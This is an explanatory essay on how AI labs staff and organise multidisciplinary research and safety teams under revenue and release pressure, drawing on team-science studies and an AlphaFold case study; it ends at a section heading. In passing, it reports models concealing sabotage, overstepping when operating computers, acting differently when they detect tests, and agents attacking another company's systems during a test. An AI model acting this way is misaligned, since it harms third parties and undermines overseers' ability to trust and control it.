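# Organising multidisciplinary research teams under commercial pressure in AI labs

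## The people, the work and the commercial pressure in an AI lab

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that develops large general-purpose AI models and usually also sells products built on them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. People in the field call the most capable models at any given time frontier models. A lab needs machine-learning researchers and engineers to build a frontier model, and security specialists, biologists, psychologists, economists, philosophers and lawyers to help them decide whether it is fit to sell. In a multidisciplinary team, people trained in different fields work on the same problem.

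Leaders of multidisciplinary research teams in AI labs work under commercial pressure, which here means the influence of revenue, rivals' releases, investors and costs on research decisions. This pressure became easier to measure in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to list its shares and made its accounts public.

### From training to release

Labs publish a long report, called a system card, with each major model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, follows the order of the work: training data and process, crowd workers, the usage policy, repeated evaluations, the choice of a safety level and the release decision. The professions in the account below are those each task calls for, and may not match Anthropic's actual staff.

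Training begins with a very large body of text and other data, from which the model learns to predict what comes next. Researchers choose the data and design the model, engineers keep thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, and lawyers advise on what data the company may use. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so in a second phase crowd workers and subject experts write and compare answers, which researchers use to adjust the model. Deciding what makes a good answer is only partly an engineering question. Psychologists and philosophers can help decide, for example, how a model should respond to a person in distress or to a request for moral advice. Lawyers and policy staff write the rules on what customers may do with the product.

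Testing draws on the widest range of fields because developers have to find out how a model behaves after they have made it. Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that developers do not design a model's specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software, and that the process is closer to growing something. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the capacity for sabotage and "evaluation awareness" (a model's ability to tell a test from real use). It also wrote a report on the model's possible welfare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 adds tests on chemical and biological weapons and on automated AI research. A biologist can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help anyone, and a security specialist can do the same for an attack on a computer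 network. A machine-learning researcher usually cannot make these judgements, but knows how to get the model to show its full ability.

The results then inform a decision about whether the model can proceed. Many labs have a safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework creates release gates, where a model can't proceed until named people have accepted stated evidence. The evidence on Opus 4.6 was mixed. Anthropic found that the model had become better at concealing sabotage and more inclined to overstep when operating a computer. Test scores could not settle whether these changes mattered. Anthropic judged that neither affected its assessment and released the model under its "AI Safety Level 3" standard.

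After a model is released, safeguards staff look for misuse, product teams build it into products people buy, and economists study how it affects jobs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's description of researchers who build macroeconomic models of AI's future effects.

AI models now do much of the engineering in all these stages. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Those are the company's own numbers, and volume of code is a poor measure of progress. Still, if engineering speeds up and expert judgement does not, projects will wait on the biologist or the lawyer, and managers with launch dates will notice the delay.

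### Research, safety, responsible AI and product work

Team names differ from lab to lab, so it is safer to sort the work by its purpose. Research is the search for new knowledge about how to build or understand models. A typical task is to find a training method that gives a model the same ability with less computing power.

Safety work covers research, testing and safeguards meant to prevent harm from misuse of a model, accidents or the model's own conduct. Anthropic's *Research* page describes a Frontier Red Team that studies what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. One job for such a team is to work with a biologist to try to get dangerous laboratory instructions out of a model before someone outside the lab does.

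Many companies use "responsible AI" to mean work on fairness, privacy, transparency and social harm. This includes checking whether a model treats a question in Hindi as it treats the same question in English. Anthropic lists a study of Claude's values across models and languages.

Product work aims at something customers will use or pay for, and a product team is accountable for usage, revenue or a launch. Putting advertisements into ChatGPT is a clear example. According to *OpenAI：上市前拚衝高營收*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in December 2026 that the advertising business had reached $3 billion a year. She admitted that this figure was extrapolated from a single day, Cyber Monday.

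Many tasks fall under two of these headings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, will not perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can be used to help or to harm. Deciding where the refusals begin is both a safety decision and a product decision. The model may help an attacker if it refuses too little, and it turns away drug companies with legitimate questions if it refuses too much. Anthropic wants such companies as customers, and Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, notes its expansion into life sciences and healthcare. The people arguing over where to set the limit each know something different: the biologist knows which questions are dangerous, the engineer knows how often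 the filter errs, and the product manager knows who is complaining.

### How the pressure reaches a researcher

Rivals' release dates matter because a frontier model becomes outdated so quickly. Grandhi, an analyst at the data company GlobalData, reports from Anthropic's prospectus for would-be shareholders that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of revenue in the September quarter. Many customers also have no long-term contract and can cut their use when a competing model improves. A month of extra testing therefore shortens an already brief period of strong sales, at least if rivals keep to their own dates. The testers' schedule is just as tight, with three sets of pre-release tests in about fourteen weeks. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July, and the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came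 out on 1 September.

Revenue targets reach staff more directly when they come from company leaders. On 3 December 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sent staff a memo that replaced weekly users with "time-discounted revenue" as the company's guiding measure. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* includes passages from a copy that CNBC saw. Discounting gives less weight to later revenue, so revenue R that arrives in t years has a present value of R/(1+r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. At an illustrative rate of 20%, $100 million counts as about $91 million if it arrives in six months and about $69 million if it arrives in two years.

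According to 聯合新聞網, the memo also tells staff to weigh the effect on revenue before they start any project. NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) reports that most projects should aim for results in about six months. Both outlets were relaying Bloomberg. The word "most" allows exceptions, but a researcher who wants eighteen months to study a slow-moving risk now has to argue for an exception.

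The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources put OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue projected over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below the internal target. They partly blamed the cool reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 布罗克曼内部发话：公司上市前要“向钱看*, a spokesperson responded that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. That may well be true, but the third quarter came before the reported shortfall at the end of November.

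Fundraising and share listings bring in investors who did not hire a lab's researchers and may never meet them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Six unnamed people told the Financial Times that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more it had hoped for in September, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). On the record, Brockman has said only that OpenAI expects to be ready to list in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

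Anthropic's outside shareholders cannot simply vote for faster releases. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that contains its prospectus, the co-founders have 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust of financially disinterested people can choose a majority of the board. Delaware law also requires the company, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. Employees still have a financial stake in the share price, however. Those other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so a tester who finds a serious fault in a new model may own shares whose value the finding would reduce.

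Teams compete most obviously over compute, the computing power that labs use to train, test and run models, because a chip processing a customer's request cannot run a safety test at the same time. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease at roughly $895.4 billion, almost all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. One set of contracts, with SpaceX's AI arm, comes to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, or some $100 million a day. Such prices give labs reason to avoid idle chips and projects that seem to distract from their main work. In *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, Ryan, citing Fortune, reports that Sam Altman has urged OpenAI staff to drop "side quests" while the company reallocates its compute and folds its robotics team into larger groups.

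Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which Grandhi attributes $2.4 billion to serving paying customers. The other $6.5 billion went to everything else, including training new models. A safety team there that asks for more chips is therefore probably competing more with the training of the next model than with current users.

Competition for staff has the weakest data, because good current figures for what labs pay to recruit researchers from one another are hard to find. Revenue per employee is a rough proxy. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and yearly revenue of more than $6.6 million for each. This suggests how much a lab can afford to offer and how much it could lose when a key person leaves, though it doesn't measure pay. Anthropic lists failure to keep key staff among its risks, according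 to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Labs compete for safety specialists too, which gives those specialists some leverage and makes their teams vulnerable to departures.

### Why the pressure cuts both ways

Safety work also depends on commercial revenue, because frontier models are expensive to study as well as to build, and revenue pays for the safety side's chips and salaries too. Brockman argues in his memo that revenue funds research and compute in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on listing day, saying that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems and that a stronger financial position strengthened its resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Both men were speaking for companies that want investors'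 money, but the weaker claim that a lab with cash in hand can better afford a delay is still plausible. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, while OpenAI is on course to burn $45 billion this year, according to The Information.

Customers push for some kinds of safety. Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, and a business that gives a model access to its files wants the model to behave predictably. Friar said that OpenAI would hold back a model it thought was too capable to release yet, and that it had to be able to make that promise in person to customers, regulators and governments.

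Buyers mainly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank will complain about an agent that deletes its records, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model would help a stranger misuse a pathogen. Labs' concern for their reputations only partly makes up for this, because one lab's caution also benefits its competitors, and their carelessness can hurt it. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a serious incident involving any lab's model could damage the whole industry. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

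An AI lab's commercial motives can be hard to separate from its reasons for enforcing its rules. In its accounts, Anthropic estimates that customers who were breaking its rules supplied 5–7% of its revenue between January and September 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of $33.24 billion. Cutting them off in August cost the company revenue. But they probably included other AI labs that were training their models on Claude's answers, so cutting them off also protected the business from copycats.

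### What outsiders can see

Most of what the public knows about what happens inside AI labs comes from the labs themselves. System cards describe tests and results in detail, but the company that wants to sell the model chooses what to include. Axios observes that companies decide when to report worrying behaviour because federal regulation is very light. Trade secrets and confidentiality hide much of the rest, including who argued for what before a release.

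Anthropic's share filing is a newer kind of evidence. It is the best available evidence on money, since US securities law makes a company liable for false statements in it. It is harder to interpret on danger. Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages, the first about models that act in unintended ways. Companies going public commonly list every hazard their lawyers can think of, so a long list is weak evidence of what managers worry about. After a close reading, thezvi thinks the filing understates the danger.

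Leaks give a closer view of daily life in the labs. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages, and more than one newsroom obtained Brockman's memo. Such documents are good evidence of what people wrote, but they do not establish what the teams then did, and the people who leak them have usually taken a side. Figures from unnamed sources are weaker evidence still, because readers cannot tell who supplied them or why. Academic researchers also interview staff, who may be unable or unwilling to speak freely about their employer.

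Even outsiders invited to investigate a lab struggle with the volume of material. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Outside investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Anthropic has since agreed to take in embedded evaluators, who work for an outside organisation and examine a lab's systems from inside it.

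## Choosing the disciplines and the size of the team

The leader of a new project has to decide which fields it needs and how many people to put on it. A lab with billions in revenue can usually afford one more salary, so the bigger drawback of adding someone is probably the time and errors that come from keeping people informed and in agreement. These tend to increase when team members have different training. With a release date approaching, a leader may leave out a field that the work needs, or bring in a specialist too late for the advice to change anything.

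### Member, adviser or neither

In *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, suggest starting with a task analysis, a list of what the work requires people to know and do. The leader then uses this list to choose the members. In a 2015 report, the National Academies described the aim as "task-related diversity", meaning differences in knowledge that the project can use.

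The leader can therefore choose disciplines by asking, for each important decision in the project, who would notice if the team got it wrong. If the present members would notice, that decision doesn't call for another field. If only an outsider would, an occasional adviser is enough when such decisions are few and the team can see them coming. The team needs a full member from the field when the work depends on that field's judgement every week, or when the present members wouldn't know what to ask. A full member helps design the project, sees the raw results and can object before the others have built on a mistake. In doubtful cases, full membership makes sense if an error would be dangerous or hard to reverse.

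Suppose a team wants to measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team has to choose which steps of the work to ask about, draw out the model's best answers, grade them, and compare them with what people could find without the model. A machine-learning researcher can draw out the answers, but choosing the steps requires knowing where real attempts fail. In grading, an engineer may miss the one mistake that would make a fluent protocol fail, or be alarmed by an answer that only repeats a textbook. These judgements come up with nearly every question, so the team should include a biologist as a full member.

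But "biologist" is too broad a hiring criterion. Someone who has only analysed genetic data may not know which laboratory steps beginners get wrong, so the task analysis calls for a biologist who has grown and handled microbes. A statistician can advise at the start on how many questions the test needs and check the analysis at the end. Once the test is built, engineers can rerun it on new models with the biologist as an adviser, until the models answer nearly every question correctly and the team needs harder ones.

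A company's records of how long people talk to a chatbot are not enough for engineers to study users' emotional reliance on their own, because heavy use is a poor measure of reliance. Someone who spends two hours a day with a chatbot may be practising Spanish, and a lonely person may use it a lot because they were already lonely. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar difficulty with teenagers and social media. Many studies have found a strong correlation between social media use and disorders of mood or body image, but evidence that the use causes the disorders is limited.

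A psychologist should probably be a full member of the team rather than review the plan once, because the definition of reliance affects whom the team studies, what it counts and how it interprets each result. An engineer should also be a full member, because the best way to find a cause is to assign users at random to different versions of the chatbot, which requires changing the product. A lawyer can advise on consent and privacy before the study starts, and again if the design changes.

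A team speeding up the code that trains a model needs only engineers, who can time each training step and check that the faster version learns as well as the old one. If the new code sends data to an outside service, a security specialist should review it, and if it changes what the model learns, the people who test the model's behaviour need to know. Engineers can recognise both situations when they arise, so these specialists can advise the team without joining it.

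Using an AI model as the adviser could save a specialist's time on a question the team can state and check, such as what a term means in another field. It helps less with questions nobody has thought to ask, and having a model grade its own answers about pathogens does not provide an independent check. The National Academies list AI tools among the technologies whose effects on science teams still need study.

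Teams can easily misapply the rule by making a specialist an adviser because membership would slow the project down. Signs of this include the specialist first seeing the study when the results are ready, and nobody being able to name a decision that the advice changed. When specialists are too involved, they sit through meetings on matters they can't judge, and members spend much of the week explaining things to one another. A specialist with low status may also be a member in name only.

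### What mixed and scattered teams cost

Good evidence on the drawbacks of mixing fields comes from universities, where publications provide a record of researchers' output. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2017) studied almost 900 scientists at research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary work, on a measure that accounted for how far apart the combined fields were, published fewer papers but received more citations.

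The lost papers might reflect the difficulty of learning and working across fields, or of getting unusual papers past journal reviewers. A lab can use a finding without getting it into a journal, so it would avoid much of the loss that reviewers cause. Its researchers would still need a long time to learn one another's methods, and would probably need it early, when the release date is already set. The higher citations are also an uncertain benefit, because they measure other researchers' attention, and a safety test can be very useful to a lab even if no one ever cites it.

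Distance between team members may do more harm than differences in their training. Cummings and Kiesler first reported this in *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), a study of 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with many disciplines reported about as many good outcomes as projects with few, but those spread over more universities reported fewer.

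Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, later examined 491 collaborations with the same funder. They looked at whether the projects had produced new knowledge, created tools and trained students, and at how the investigators had coordinated. Projects did better when investigators clearly divided responsibility for tasks and passed knowledge to one another. Investigators on projects with more universities coordinated less and achieved less. A mediation analysis, which estimates how far one factor works through another, indicated that insufficient coordination explained their poorer results.

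The finding can't fully establish the cause, because people may also stop coordinating when a project is already failing, but a leader can still act on it. A lab with offices on two continents, or one that works with an outside biosecurity firm, faces some of the same barriers as two universities working together. A good biologist in the same office may help such a project more than an eminent one who joins a call every two weeks. If the team has to be spread across sites, the 2015 recommendations, which the National Academies reprint in their newer report, are to build a common vocabulary and to consider giving each site some tasks it can do semi-independently, which reduces the need for constant messages.

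### How many people to put on the team

A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each person can pair with n−1 others and this counts every pair twice. Six people therefore have 15 possible links and 12 people have 66, so doubling the team more than quadruples the links. Nobody uses every possible link, so the formula shows how fast the burden can grow but is a poor guide to the actual hours.

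The leader could instead split the 12 people into two groups of six and make one person in each responsible for contact with the other group. Each group has 15 internal links, and the link between the two contact people brings the total to 31. The split removes 35 links, all between people in different groups.

That saving comes with a loss of information. What an ordinary member of one group knows must now pass to that group's liaison, then to the other group's liaison, and then to the person who needs it. If each of these three steps preserves 90% of what matters, about 73% arrives (0.9³). At 80% a step, about half does. These rates are illustrative, and the greater loss may be in what nobody passes on at all. For example, a biologist might mention that a laboratory step needs equipment few people own, and a liaison trained in machine learning may not pass this on because they don't realise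 it should change how the team scores the model's answers. The groups also lose contact if either liaison falls ill.

A second liaison pair removes that single point of failure and brings the total to only 32 links. Even pairing every member with a counterpart in the other group brings it to 36, little more than half of 66. Liaisons who understand both fields will lose less information when they relay it. The leader can also put people from both fields in each group, so that less information has to pass between the groups.

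The formula assigns the same effort to every link, which is unlikely to be right when some links connect people without a common vocabulary. If a link between an engineer and a biologist takes twice the effort of a link within either field, the nine cross-field links in a team with three of each raise its burden from 15 to 24. With six of each, the 36 cross-field links raise the burden from 66 to 102. Doubling the team therefore quadruples the extra effort of mixing the fields, from nine to 36.

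*Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (2013), by Cummings, Kiesler and two colleagues, reports a similar pattern in 549 real research groups. It compares their publications and citations before their projects started with those five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but the gain from extra members was smaller in groups with more disciplines or institutions. The researchers suggest that diversity may work better in smaller, more cohesive units. This roughly fits the 2005 result if adding a second field does little harm in a small team and much more in a large one, though the two studies measured success differently.

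Small teams may also produce a different kind of work. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. For each one they counted the later works that cited it without its sources (a), those that cited it together with its sources (b), and those that cited only its sources (c). The disruption score is

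(a − b) / (a + b + c).

A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the work as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means that they treated it as an extension of earlier work. Scores fell as teams grew. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it is not simply that larger teams attract different people. But people may still choose small teams for their stranger ideas, and the score depends on citation habits. A long reference list gives later authors more sources to cite, which can lower the paper's score however original it is.

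This gives labs a modest reason to have a small group search for undescribed kinds of failure. Extending a known test to 40 languages may suit a larger group. Larger teams have mixed results on other measures too. *Size and diversity of research teams does not automatically equate to better research outcomes* (2023) reports on an analysis of 1.4 million papers, led by Sorin Krammer of the University of Surrey, in which large teams often had more impact but struggled to get into the top journals.

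Experiments can get closer to cause and effect. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* (2016), Watts, Mao and Suri had 47 online teams of one to 32 people map reports from a crisis. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, but they collaborated more as the teams grew, and the largest teams outperformed the same number of independent workers. The participants were temporary online workers doing a task that needed no specialist training, so the results are more useful for understanding effort than for understanding how to mix biologists with engineers. Watts and colleagues also found that neither theory nor earlier evidence consistently favoured large or small teams for complex tasks.

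Since nothing here gives an ideal team size, a leader might start with the fewest people who can competently judge every decision in the task analysis, and add someone only when no one on the team can judge one of them. A team has probably grown too large when members learn of decisions afterwards and meetings consist mostly of reports. It is too small if everything waits for one specialist whose work no one else can check. AI models may also shift the balance between fields. At a lab like Anthropic, where models already write most of the code, a team testing biological risks may need a second biologist more than another engineer.

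### From universities to companies

Nearly all of these studies are correlational, comparing teams that already exist. Scientists choose their collaborators, and projects on hard problems may both involve more fields and fail more often. The studies of National Science Foundation projects also exclude unfunded proposals. A leader can use this research to see which difficulties tend to accompany large, mixed or scattered teams, but not to estimate how much a particular evaluation would gain from one psychologist.

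Mixed teams should be easier to run in a lab than in a university, because a lab can assign people to a project and reward them for it, whereas the National Academies find that university rules on promotion and authorship often discourage team research. But labs may give these teams less time. The study of 549 groups measured output five to nine years after the projects started, while OpenAI's leadership now wants results from most projects in about six months. A mixed team that first produced results in its third year would count as a success in the study but might not last that long at OpenAI. Finding a serious fault also counts as success for a lab's test team, whereas a university team that finds one in its own work may have nothing to publish.

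In their newest report, the National Academies found few studies of science teams in particular and took many of their recommendations from research on teams in general. They say only that the recommended practices "offer the potential" to improve results if leaders adapt them to their circumstances. They also report that whole teams are difficult to recruit for studies, and that scientists are often too busy to take part or doubt the methods of social science.

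Evidence borrowed from other kinds of teams may suit a company better than a university. The National Academies noted in 2015 that more than half a century of research on team effectiveness had dealt mainly with business, the military and health care. This research includes corporate project teams that try to combine the knowledge of different departments, much as a lab asks its engineers, lawyers and biologists to do. But unlike a team launching an ordinary product, which usually knows what it is trying to make, a team studying a new model may not yet know what it is looking for.

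### Whether AI research needs social scientists

Leaders often justify hiring social scientists by arguing that engineers will otherwise overlook AI's effects on society. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) tested part of this claim on 101,919 technical AI papers posted to arXiv between 2014 and 2024. They sorted authors into fields by their earlier publications, counting someone purely as a computer scientist if at least 90% of those were in computing or engineering. They then trained a program on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise mentions of values such as fairness and safety, or issues such as misinformation and public health.

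Teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, paid the most attention to society. On average, 20.9% of the sentences in their papers were about society, compared with 7.8% for teams of only computer scientists. A social issue was the main research question in 35% of their papers and in 8% of the computer scientists' papers. The gap in the share of sentences narrowed to about 5.6 percentage points when Markus and colleagues controlled for year, subfield, team size and paper length.

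Over time, though, computer scientists working without other fields increased their share of all the socially oriented sentences, from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024. The share from teams with social scientists or humanities scholars fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The share from the remaining mixed teams, all of which included natural or medical scientists, hardly changed.

Engineers may have taken up the social concerns themselves. Computer-science-only teams did not write a significantly larger share of all papers over the decade, so they seem to have written more about society in the papers they did write. Markus and colleagues suggest that conference rules on impact statements, specialist workshops and conditions on funding may have encouraged this. The field has also moved from basic methods towards applications, which raise social questions. Some of those counted as computer scientists may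 be computational social scientists, who study society with computing methods and whose publication records don't show their other expertise.

The more pessimistic reading is that engineers are displacing other fields. Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars also produced a declining share of papers overall. The program counted mentions without judging their quality, and under the study's labelling rules, even a brief reference to political tweets as data qualified. A paper can therefore score well on mental health without measuring it properly.

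However, a falling share is weak evidence of displacement in a growing field. If the total amount of socially oriented text grew more than about sevenfold over the decade, teams with social scientists wrote more of it in 2024 than in 2014 despite their smaller share. The study also did not cover the journals of the social sciences, where many social scientists publish, or much of the work inside companies. Both readings may be partly true. Together they weaken the case for hiring a social scientist merely to remind engineers to consider society, but leave open whether engineers can study it well on their own.

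Davies and colleagues make the stronger case that social scientists bring knowledge engineers lack. Their position paper on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI labs build, uses examples from other research and reports no new experiment. They argue that AI researchers are well placed to design technical changes to a model, while social scientists are better at explaining how a technology affects power in society and anticipating what will happen when people use it. Engineers still have to turn those insights into something they can measure and a model can learn.

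Davies and colleagues give examples of problems that arise well before release. Developers often adjust a model to crowd workers' ratings and describe the result as alignment with "human values", although values differ between people and cultures. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, and only 19% of its biographies are about women. A social scientist who joins for the final tests can point out such problems, but correcting them then may mean repeating expensive work. Davies and colleagues therefore want social scientists involved at every stage of research and development. This is persuasive if it means that some projects at every stage need them, but it would be excessive as a rule for every project, as the training-code example shows.

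They also argue that responsibility may be profitable. They cite financial research in which companies with strong social and environmental records had better results, including an estimate that such companies received 65% lower penalties from prosecutors. This evidence is uncertain, because profitable companies can more easily afford good records. In a contrary example they give, researchers inside Facebook and Instagram found that simple changes to the recommendation system could reduce harm to teenagers' mental health. The company closed the teams and never adopted the changes at scale, because they also reduced advertising revenue. The researchers had the right expertise, but commercial pressure still prevented the company from acting fully on their findings.

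In an appendix, Davies and colleagues acknowledge that interdisciplinary research can be expensive and slow, and that competing priorities can blur a project's focus. They call for fuller analyses of costs and benefits. A leader could do a rough analysis for the study of emotional reliance by weighing a psychologist's salary and the weeks the team would spend learning to work together against the cost of repeating a study that had measured the wrong thing. The same analysis for the training code would show costs and almost no benefit.

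## Dividing the work among specialists and joining the results

After choosing a team, its leader has to decide who does what and how to combine their work into one result. Specialists can each do their part well and still produce a test that measures the wrong thing.

Suppose a psychologist at a lab worries that the lab's chatbot encourages lonely users to depend on it, for instance by presenting itself as a better listener than their friends. An engineer on the same project can run the chatbot through thousands of conversations. Before the next model goes on sale, the lab wants them to find out how often it encourages this dependence.

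### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, specialists hand the work over in sequence. A psychologist defines a behaviour, an engineer builds a test for it, and a product manager receives the results. Everyone works at their own pace, and a manager can easily schedule the steps. This suits routine work, such as rerunning an established test on a new model. If the definition is new, though, the engineer has to guess what the psychologist left out. A wrong guess may go unnoticed until the end, when the psychologist is busy with something else.

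Red teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, often seem to discover faults late. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were close to it. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. By then a fault in the basic design is expensive to correct, and colleagues have a reason to resist hearing about it.

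An advisory service keeps the psychologist in a group of specialists who answer questions from many projects. One psychologist can then help ten teams, which suits a lab that employs only a few psychologists. But an adviser who has never read the chatbot's conversations can give only general advice. Requests are also likely to pile up in the weeks before a launch.

An embedded specialist works inside another team and usually answers to its manager. A psychologist embedded with the engineers can read the conversations as they come in and correct a misunderstanding the same day. But over time she may lose touch with her own field, and her manager may be unable to judge her work. She may also start to think like the engineers. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the training method suggests they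 will be, and become less creative.

In a temporary team, people from several fields set aside most of their other duties until they have solved a shared problem. They succeed or fail together, so the psychologist has a reason to care whether the engineer's code works. This arrangement disrupts other projects the most, because they lose these people for months. It can also leave nobody responsible for a test once the team breaks up.

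The choice between dividing the work and doing it together depends largely on whether anyone can specify the parts in advance. If a psychologist can write a definition that an engineer will apply correctly without asking questions, handing it over is quick and safe. Otherwise, they need to work together until they have a test they both trust. They could then pass it to a group that runs it on each new model, with the psychologist as an adviser. Direct comparisons of these arrangements in AI labs are hard to find, so the evidence for each comes from interviews, small experiments and one unusually well-documented project.

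### AlphaFold as a team with one goal

AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Determining a single shape in the laboratory can take biologists years. Most of what outsiders know about the AlphaFold team comes from what its leaders said after it succeeded.

DeepMind's AlphaFold team did not divide its work by academic discipline. Its leader, John Jumper, had trained in mathematics, physics and theoretical chemistry. According to Williams's *Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (2020), he was one of only two people with a "bio background" on a team that grew to 20. The others were physicists and computer scientists, and few knew much about proteins at the start. Jumper wondered whether to teach them at all. He said most had become structural biologists anyway after a year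 or more of treating AlphaFold as a computing problem.

The team also drew on biological knowledge from outside. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*, Jumper (2024) thanks the experimental biologists whose results fill the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 190,000 structures. He also thanks the community around CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict protein shapes before the answers become public.

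The first AlphaFold won CASP in 2018 but wasn't accurate enough for most biologists to use. A neural network predicted the distances between parts of a protein, then a separate procedure searched for a shape that fitted them. At about that time, the team tried feeding the predicted distances into a new network that produced the shape directly. The new version scored about two points lower on GDT, a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Jumper and his colleagues nevertheless took it as strong evidence that one system could learn the whole task, and they built the second AlphaFold that way, although a manager who looked only at the score might have cancelled the work.

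Accounts differ on who decided to start again. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, says he made the decision about six months after the contest. Marshall Scholars' *The Prediction Problem* credits Jumper, who had just taken charge of the team. Either way, someone had authority over the whole system and could discard parts that specialists had spent months improving. The team also kept much of its experience. In his slides, Jumper credits 19 people with the first AlphaFold and 34 with the second, with 11 people on both lists.

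A clear score helped them join the parts. Jumper could see each day whether the predictions were improving, and the team could remove any component and measure the loss. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* describes such a test on two of the protein sequence databases the system uses. Removing one reduced average accuracy by 0.4 GDT points and removing the other reduced it by 0.7, but removing both reduced it by 6.1, because either database could largely compensate for the loss of the other. Two specialists who each tested only their own database would have concluded that neither mattered much.

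Outside experts could also challenge the results. In April 2020 a computational biologist told the team that its model of a coronavirus protein was wrong in three ways, partly because it conflicted with a 2006 paper. The team spent a month trying to get AlphaFold to produce the expected shape and failed. Jumper told Williams that the earlier experiment was sound but researchers had misinterpreted it, and that almost all of the team's conclusions were right.

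Most safety questions lack the conditions that made this way of working possible. Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, but no archive holds 190,000 conversations labelled with an agreed degree of emotional dependence. A protein also stays the same while researchers study it, whereas a chatbot changes with each release, its users change their habits, and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. CASP tested AlphaFold independently of DeepMind, but labs often design and grade their own safety tests.

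AlphaFold also had patient funding. DeepMind lost $572 million in 2018, but its parent company, Alphabet, kept funding it. The team planned in six-month cycles, and Jumper recalled that the first three months usually brought no improvement and some despair. OpenAI's leaders now set a six-month target for most projects, which might give a team like this only one cycle.

Some safety questions come close to AlphaFold's conditions. For example, a computer can check whether a model has broken into a test network, so engineers and security specialists could work towards a shared score. The psychologist's question about dependence has no ready-made score, so much of the team's work is designing a good one.

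### The translator's role

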